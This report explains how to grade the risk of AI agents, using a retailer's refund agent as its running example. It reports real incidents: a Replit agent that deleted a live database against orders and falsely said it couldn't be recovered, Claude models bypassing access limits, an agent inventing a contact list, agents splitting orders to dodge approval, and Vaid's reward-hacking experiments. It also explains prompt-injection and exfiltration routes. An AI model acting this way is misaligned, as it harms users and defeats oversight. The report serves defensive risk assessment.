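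ExxonMobil uses a group of agents to find and repair gaps in drilling-sensor data. Together the agents are capable of C4, but the company holds them at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. Another system helps engineers interpret some 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but stays at A2 because its conclusions often need an engineer's judgement, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

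A3 is a looser standard than "eyes on" suggests. It calls for approval, reversibility or some other mitigation, so an A3 agent might act without approval if staff can undo its work. Two A3 agents could therefore have very different amounts of human involvement. The two cases show how ExxonMobil chose a level, but they don't measure how many errors its supervisors catch.

### How often reviewers catch bad actions

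Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Measuring what reviewers miss means testing them with requests that are known to be bad.

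Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, a model that checks each action beforehand, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). By the earlier formula, 1/(1 − c), removing reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors raises the expected loss by only about 16%.

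The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer working on their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. In August 2026 it made this classifier, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, where the default had been to ask users to approve each action.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

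People outside the software industry did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Of these participants, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some may have welcomed the call, although nobody had asked for it. Excluding it, the approval rate falls to 32%.

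Another 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement.

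Reviewing finished work has similar problems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable attempts at these two tasks. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the faulty solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

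| Study | Reviewers | How often bad work came up | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt in a session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
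| Hossain and colleagues, consequence spelled out | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 76% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show what caused the gaps, but reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest. A reviewer has good reason to read each request carefully when half of them are unsafe, whereas the retailer's employee sees about one mistaken refund in a hundred. The higher catch rates may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers would catch from an agent that is usually right.

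### Fatigue and over-trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

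A reliable agent also gives people little practice at stepping in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what a system is doing, yet must still be ready to act at the critical moment. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that alertness fades quickly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small and come from different tasks, though the gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

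Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a similar decline with a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action until it reaches 20%. When this reviewer checked all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% did, even though some dangerous actions skipped review.

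Turan assumed the decline, so the simulation shows only that extra approvals could make a system less safe. Real reviewers also start out much less accurate than the simulated one. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of their failure. Fewer prompts would probably help, but the remaining ones would also have to be easier to judge.

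Many users respond to repeated prompts by switching them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about such decisions. They warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue. An assessor should check the settings people use as well as the defaults.

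Anthropic sees some of this shift as a change in how people supervise. In its earlier study of autonomy, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. However, users can't interrupt in time if an action finishes in a second, and interruptions are only indirect evidence of good supervision. The most common reasons for them were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

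### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends that organisations audit human oversight by measuring how often reviewers reject or change an action (the override rate) and how long they take (the response time). A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and a short response time may indicate fatigue or automation bias. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from those of other reviewers.

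The override rate can be a misleading measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. The retailer's agent gets ten of its 1,000 daily refunds wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject exactly those ten, for an override rate of 1%. A reviewer who rejected ten refunds at random would have the same override rate but would catch an error only about once every ten days.

Response time is more informative, but it is not enough by itself. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have been spent on repairs. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the consequence spelled out decided faster than those who had to read a log, and they did not approve more unsafe requests. A one-second approval of a complicated refund is a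 warning sign, but a slow approval does not prove that anyone read the request. Activity is no better a guide, since programmers who resolved the defect spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

Planting errors is a more direct check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known-bad outputs to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. The retailer could measure c, the share of errors the reviewer catches, by adding fake refund claims that break the returns policy. Software would block the payment if an employee approved one.

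The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If employees catch 40 out of 50, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so removing review could multiply losses by between three and nine. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since an employee who spots crude fakes may still miss subtle fraud.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. If approvals exceed it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. IMDA adds that reviewers need training in how agents fail and enough expertise to judge the work. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

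### When approval should lower the grade

Hsu and colleagues treat the autonomy tier as a claim that evidence can disprove, so that an ineffective sign-off does not qualify an agent for a low tier. If the approval logs show that reviewers approve actions reflexively, the claim fails. A T2 agent with an inattentive reviewer may even be more dangerous than a T4 agent, because it has neither effective approval nor the software limits and tested safe state that T4 requires.

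The approval button in version 2 of the refund agent should therefore lower that version's risk rating only slightly until the retailer has tested the employees who use it. If they catch only 14% of planted errors, the retailer should rate version 2 close to version 3.

Auto mode replaces the person who approves actions with a classifier. A scale based on human involvement then gives the agent a higher autonomy grade, even if the classifier stops more dangerous actions than the person would. Assessors can avoid this by recording human involvement separately from the share of bad actions that all the checks combined stop. They should also test the classifier. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user.

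Requiring approval helps establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. IMDA holds that organisations and the people who oversee their agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and an approval record shows who allowed an action and when. That helps investigators and may encourage reviewers to take more care. Accountability is a good reason to require approval, but a signature alone doesn't make harm less likely, and it is unfair to blame an employee for approving a file whose contents the approval prompt did not show.

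Approval also blocks some rare, grave actions. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy data worth $1 million. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of such commands saves an average of $136,000 for every 10,000 prompts. At 16 seconds a prompt, the work takes about 44 hours and costs about $1,100 at $25 an hour. Even poor review is well worth paying for here, but it still leaves an expected loss of $864,000, so it does not justify moving the agent to a low tier.

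People can also catch some of what an automated check misses, though perhaps not much. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which focuses their attention on a few decisions. The retailer could do the same by asking employees to approve only refunds over $200 and showing them the customer's claim beside the relevant rule. If employees then caught most of the planted errors, the approval step would justify a lower grade for those large refunds, but the smaller ones would still count as unreviewed.

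## Tool access and permission to change outside systems

Approval affects how many bad actions get through. An agent's tools and permissions determine what a bad action can do. A reviewer can grade tool access in six steps, each of which makes a new kind of harm possible:

| Step | Refund-desk example | New harm | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox only | Processes made-up orders in an isolated copy of the system | Wrong results that someone later relies on | Yes, by deleting the sandbox, provided it really is isolated |
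| Internal reading | Looks up orders and customer records | Reveals information to someone with no right to see it | No; the retailer can only prevent further disclosure |
| Internal writing | Changes order records or stock levels | Corrupts or deletes data that other people and systems rely on | Usually, if a backup exists and someone notices in time |
| External reading | Opens customers' emails and links | An outsider's text can steer the agent, and web requests can carry data out | Staff can restart the agent but cannot recall leaked data |
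| External writing | Pays refunds, sends emails, fills in other companies' forms | Harms people who never chose to use the agent | Only partly; a second email can correct the first but not unsend it |
| General use of a computer | Operates an employee's screen, browser and accounts | Any of the above, in combinations nobody listed in advance | Depends on the worst action those accounts allow |

The order is only a rough guide to severity. An agent that can read every patient's medical record may be more dangerous than one that can move meetings in a staff calendar, even though only the second has write access. Agents can also skip steps, as when a web research agent reads outside pages without access to any internal data. It is therefore worth recording the highest step an agent reaches, every permission it has, and how many records or how much money each permission covers.

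An agent belongs on the lowest step only if its sandbox works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. These agents were meant to be on the lowest step but were actually near the top. Some sandboxes are also off by default. The security company Sophos cites OpenClaw, an agent program that isolates its tool calls only if the user turns isolation on, and whose own documentation describes the isolation as imperfect.

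General computer use is hard to grade for a different reason. The retailer can cap a payment tool because it does only one thing, but a browser agent can do many. Anthropic points out that such an agent can visit addresses, fill in forms, press buttons and download files, and that an attacker who influences it can exploit all of these actions. Limiting clicks would do very little, so the retailer would have to limit the accounts the agent is logged in to.

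### Whether people can undo an action

People can undo a change only if a copy of the earlier state exists and the agent can't destroy that copy. They also have to notice the error in time. If version 3 of the refund agent marks the wrong order as refunded, an employee can correct the entry in a minute. If the agent has been making this mistake for a month, the stock system has probably reordered goods based on the wrong entries, and correcting them won't cancel those orders.

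Some actions can be compensated for but not reversed. The retailer can ask customers to return a mistaken refund, and many will, but some may already have spent the money, and asking takes staff time and loses goodwill. Disclosure is harder to remedy, because once a stranger has read a customer's address, the retailer can only warn the customer.

When an agent changes an outside system, it can be unclear at the time whether the change is reversible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then falsely told him that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin recovered it, but he would have lost it permanently if he had believed the agent.

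Lemkin's ban on changes was an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which prevents the agent from taking the dangerous action. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, generally recommends using fixed controls outside the agent to limit its tools, operations and data, because persuasion cannot change them. When grading an agent, a reviewer should count an action as unavailable only if software blocks it. Instructions not to take an action belong under autonomy, where they make a mistake less likely but not impossible.

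### Why reading outside content is risky

External reading ranks above internal writing, even though reading a web page changes nothing, because the page can contain instructions that the agent follows. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains the mechanism in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The software around a model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just read into one sequence of text. The model follows instructions in that text, but it can't reliably tell which of them came from someone entitled to give them.

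At the refund desk, the outside text could be the reason a customer gives for returning an item. A fraudster might instead enter what looks like a manager's note authorising a larger refund. In version 3 that note could trigger a payment, so reading outside text and having write access multiply each other's risk.

Tools for reading can also send information out. An agent opens a web page by sending a request, and the address in that request can contain data. Willison notes that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can leak data in the same way. A permission labelled "read-only web access" may therefore allow a small amount of external writing.

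*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user. By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of similar reports involving products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave, because they had no dependable way to stop the model from being fooled.

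### Rules about combinations

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a warning about three capabilities that are dangerous together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data.

An agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and send information out can be tricked into following an attacker's instructions to look up data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents this attack. Simon Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that promise to filter out attacks, because a filter that stops 95% of them still fails against an attacker who can keep trying.

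Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It allows an agent no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties and cannot be split between sessions, Meta requires supervision, through either human approval or another reliable validation method. An agent may also switch to a different pair of properties partway through a task. For example, it could research on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any malicious text it picked up would still be in its memory, but the agent could not send the data out.

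The two lists differ most in their last item. The trifecta concerns data theft, so it doesn't cover an injection that makes an agent delete files or pay a fraudster. Meta's [C] does cover these cases because it includes changes of state, which Willison (2025) welcomed in *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's [B] is also broader, since a system can be sensitive without holding private data. Willison wants people to avoid combining all three items, whereas Meta accepts the combination with a person in the loop.

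The two rules give different results for the refund agent:

| Version | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| 1: answers questions from the order database | Present if the agent can read other customers' orders, since its answer can reveal them to the person asking | [A] and [B], so allowed, unless an answer counts as external communication |
| 2: drafts refunds for an employee to approve | As version 1 if it also answers customers; a false refund falls outside the rule | All three, allowed because an employee approves each payment |
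| 3: pays refunds and emails customers by itself | Present | All three without supervision, so not allowed |

Version 1 is riskier than it looks because it could reveal other customers' orders to an attacker. Meta classes a public travel assistant that answers questions as [AB], so it evidently does not treat an answer to the user as external communication. That makes sense when the agent works for the user, but at a refund desk the user is a member of the public and might be the attacker. The retailer can solve this by having the database return only the logged-in customer's orders, so that the agent can reveal only what that customer already knows.

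Version 2 complies with the Rule of Two only because an employee approves the payments, so its safety depends on how reliably that employee catches bad ones. Meta acknowledges that a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

To make version 3 comply, the retailer could remove [A] by replacing the free-text box with a menu of reasons and stopping the agent from reading emails. Or it could bring back approval. More cheaply, it could let the agent pay refunds only to the original card, up to the price paid, and send only standard emails to the address on the order. Version 3 would still have all three properties, because a payment changes a bank balance, but a fraudster could gain at most the price of one order from each successful injection.

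An agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marks the pair [AC] as safe, although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Meta's example of [AC] is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites. A malicious page might lead it to submit false information to a third party. Willison admitted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

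The pair [BC] also has a gap. Replit's agent had access to a live database and permission to change it, and no outsider had planted instructions. An agent like that satisfies the Rule of Two and could still delete everything. Meta limits the rule to the most serious consequences of prompt injection and says that compliance is not enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with all three properties should therefore get a higher tier, but having only two is not enough to justify a low one.

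### How often prompt injection succeeds

Meta presents its rule as a temporary measure until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025. Anthropic publishes success rates for attacks on its models. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report some of these rates, and Cross gives a figure from OpenAI.

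| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Browser, attacker who adapts over 100 attempts | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
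| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside content | About 2.9% | Cross |

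Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. But it also says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

The tests differ too much to rank the companies, but the results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, an attack usually succeeded eventually. A risk tier based on the model's name would not reflect this difference.

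Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, but with diminishing returns. If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The measured rate was still below 79% after 200. Attacks must therefore have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. The retailer can't know which kind of scenario its refund desk resembles without testing it.

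The zero for Opus 5 is still consistent with some risk. Real attackers choose whatever works, so the 129 scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks. Even if they were, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in 20. Willison's post about the Rule of Two also describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by 14 researchers that tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adjust their methods. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

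Companies now have trouble measuring further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests, so the company trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. *FrontierBreach*, a report by PromptArmor, reports that the company's attacks on office tasks work against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. Developers, who benefit when their models look safe, disclose very different amounts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for four settings, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, and Google published no results.

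Suppose that five fraudsters a day each try up to 15 times to trick version 3, and that each has a 2.0% chance of succeeding, as in Gray Swan's test. One of them will succeed about every ten days. If the payment tool is capped at $200, that costs the retailer an average of $20 a day, which it may well accept. If the same agent can email the whole customer database to any address, one success in ten days would be a disaster. A low injection rate is therefore a good reason to relax the rules for an agent that can do little damage, but a much weaker one for an agent with broad access. The retailer should measure the rate on its own system before relying on it.

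### Harm without an attacker

An agent that resisted every prompt injection could still misuse its access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

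Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security-test incidents. They still matter for grading risk, because many people would regard web access for an internal test as harmless. Submitting a form on a live website is external writing, whatever the purpose of the test. Accessing restricted data does not change the website, so a ban on external writing alone might not have prevented that access.

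Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It could instead have asked staff to approve each form or given the models firmer instructions. Removing access moves the evaluations to a lower step, and their safety no longer depends on a reviewer's attention or the model's judgement. However, an agent tested on copies of websites may behave differently on real ones.

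### Reading, writing and autonomy on one scale

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* combines permissions and autonomy in four "scopes", each with its own security controls. It uses "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action-space, and illustrates the scopes with an agent that arranges meetings:

| Scope | What the meeting agent does | Agency | Autonomy | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
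| 1, no agency | Finds free times; the user books the meeting | None | None | Read-only permissions, fixed workflow |
| 2, prescribed agency | Suggests a time and sends the invitation after the user approves | Limited | Limited | Approval gate, record of each decision |
| 3, supervised agency | Books the best time as soon as the user asks for a meeting | High | High | Full log of actions, isolated tools |
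| 4, full agency | Sees in the notes of one meeting that six people agreed to another, and books it unasked | Full | Full | Continuous monitoring, automatic containment |

Versions 1 and 2 of the refund agent fit scopes 1 and 2, respectively. Version 3 fits scope 3 if a customer's request starts it, and moves towards scope 4 if it starts by itself whenever a returned parcel reaches the warehouse. The scale works here because the retailer added write access before removing approval.

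AWS defines agency and autonomy separately and notes that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, but in its matrix they always rise together. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Ken Huang (2025) argues that this single scale cannot properly place an agent that only reads but works entirely by itself. He also objects to the name "no agency", because a read-only agent still decides which records to search and how to combine them, and can expose confidential information by doing so.

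Suppose the retailer adds a fraud checker that searches every refund record overnight and sends staff a list of suspicious claims. It has no write access apart from that list, and nobody approves its searches. It doesn't belong in scope 1, where a person starts each task and the steps are fixed, or in scope 4, where agents have broad power to change systems. It also needs very different controls from version 2, which can change something but only with approval:

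| | Overnight fraud checker | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High: starts and directs its own searches | Low: an employee approves every refund |
| Worst likely failure | Exposes thousands of customers' records | An employee approves a false claim |
| Useful controls | A limit on records per hour, alerts for unusual searches, no outgoing connections | A clear approval screen, a cap on payments, planted errors to test employees |
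| Controls that do little | Approval of payments, because it makes none; backups, because it changes nothing | A limit on records per hour, because it reads one order at a time |

Putting both agents in scope 2 as a compromise would require approval for actions the fraud checker never takes, and would leave its access to customer records almost unprotected.

Huang replaces the single scale with a grid that classifies agents by access (read, write or both) and autonomy (low, medium or high). His read-only example is a fraud detection agent that analyses millions of transactions a day but cannot block any. He suggests limiting it to 100,000 queries an hour and alerting staff if one session accesses more than 50,000 customer records. For an agent that writes with approval, he recommends trial runs and a mandatory way to reverse every change. The numbers are illustrative, and he gives no measurements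 of how well the controls work.

The grid is better than a single scale at matching controls to agents, but it does not establish which agent is riskier. Huang describes the fraud detection agent as inherently less risky than one that writes with approval. Yet his proposed score, which multiplies 1 to 3 points for permissions by 1 to 3 points for autonomy, gives the fraud detection agent 3 and the supervised writing agent 2. Either ranking can be right, because a leak of 50,000 records is far worse than a mistaken entry in a staff calendar but far less harmful than an approved command that shuts down a factory. The grid also puts a note in an internal log and a payment to a stranger in the same category, so its users would still have to record whether a change reaches people outside the organisation and whether staff can undo it.

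## Several agents working together

An agent's tools can include other agents. In version 4 of the refund desk, the coordinating agent cannot look up an order or pay a customer, but it can get both done by messaging an agent that can. An assessor who grades each agent by its own permissions will miss this indirect access. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their analysis covers agents that a single organisation controls.

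### Three arrangements

The three patterns that IMDA describes expose a refund desk to different failures:

| Arrangement | At the refund desk | How a mistake travels | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The order agent passes its findings to the refund agent, which passes the result to the email agent | Forward, with each later agent building on it | The first agent, because everyone else depends on it |
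| Supervisor | A coordinating agent divides up the work and combines the results | From the coordinator to every specialist, or from one specialist through the coordinator to the rest | The coordinator |
| Swarm | Several agents discuss disputed claims and hand cases to one another | In any direction, and back again | Agreement between agents, which can look like evidence |

Specialist agents under a supervisor generally don't see the whole task, so they can't easily tell when the supervisor has misunderstood it. Reid and colleagues are more concerned about groupthink in a swarm. They also describe a fourth arrangement, in which each department deploys an agent for its own job and the agents later start interacting. A company can easily end up with this arrangement by accident, and it is the one where conflicting goals are most likely to cause trouble.

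### How failures pass between agents

**Errors passed on as facts.** Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents do their jobs properly, given what they received. A person would probably have questioned a tenfold jump, but agents tend to accept one another's output without checking whether it is plausible.

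Something similar happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute's follow-up analysis, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

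Having one agent check another works poorly if both make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to catch the ten refunds a day that the first gets wrong. If the second agent errs in 1% of cases, independently of the first, it will miss one of those mistakes about every ten days. If it runs on the same model and misreads the same clause of the returns policy in half of those cases, it will miss five a day.

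A more capable model might not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus with almost no error correction, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that this is because better models also produce more persuasive explanations for their wrong answers. An upgrade could therefore reduce initial errors but make the remaining ones harder to correct.

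An agent can gain access through another agent. The email agent in version 4 has no access to payments, but it can ask the refund agent to make one. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when it misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Language models are particularly prone to this failure because developers generally don't train them to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. Some agents can also start new agents and delegate work to them. If an employee stops the original agent, the new ones may keep running unless the software shuts them down too.

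IMDA gives a hypothetical example of two agents with conflicting goals. A support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. In a longer example from Reid and colleagues, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to limit the cash tied up in unsold inventory. The second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders over $10,000, and the first responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999. Each purchase complies with the rule, so large orders go through without approval. An assessor should therefore check whether a threshold applies to each action or to the total over a period.

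Pricing agents at competing companies could collude without being told to, by watching one another's prices and settling on higher ones. Researchers have studied this behaviour in conventional pricing algorithms and, as IMDA notes, are now studying it in agents built on language models. A company that tested only its own agent would miss this, because the harm depends on how competitors' agents respond.

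### Who governs the agents

The retailer can retrain, restrict or switch off its own agents, but it can't do any of that to a competitor's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses this difference to define three governance tiers. The tier depends on the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Governance tier | Who sets the rules | Example for the retailer | Basis for trusting another agent | Who can apply controls |
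|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The four agents in version 4 | The organisation knows where each agent came from | The retailer |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | The retailer's agent deals with other sellers' agents on a marketplace | The marketplace or agreement vouches for participants | The retailer and whoever runs the shared framework |
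| Open | Nobody governs the whole environment | The refund agent deals with customers' personal agents | Verification of each interaction, or none | The retailer, plus voluntary action by many others |

Risks accumulate from one tier to the next. A marketplace agent can still fail in all the ways described above, and it also deals with agents whose owners have different interests and whose workings the retailer cannot inspect. In an open environment, the retailer may not even know who owns the other agents.

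These governance tiers classify how far an organisation's control reaches, whereas the risk tiers used so far also reflect how much damage its agents could do. An agent that tells strangers' agents the shop's opening hours is in the open tier but nearly harmless, while an agent that controls a chemical plant is dangerous even if one company governs everything it touches. The governance tier is more useful as a separate entry in the assessment, because it shows which safeguards the organisation can impose.

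A company can also easily get this wrong by assuming that a customer-facing system is in the singular tier because it expects the users to be people. If a customer sends a personal AI agent to ask for the refund, the system includes an agent that the retailer doesn't govern. This could happen even to version 1, which only answers questions, without the retailer changing anything.

Many multi-agent systems are currently fairly simple. The Gradient Institute consulted companies in 2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding, where one agent often starts others to work on parts of a task. Customer-facing systems tended to pass a query from one component to the next with its full context, and usually had only one agent active at a time. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, so raising the risk tier for every product labelled "multi-agent" would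 also raise it for many systems that behave much like a single agent.

### How cheating spreads through a team

If the risk comes partly from interaction, tests of single agents should miss some of it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Vaid preregistered the designs and predictions of its 17 experiments, which involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models.

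Each agent received a programming problem with a test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed. Agents were told not to change or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent was honest if it submitted correct code or reported the fault, and cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

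In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

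Variations on the experiment show how much the label and the team's messages mattered. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
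| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

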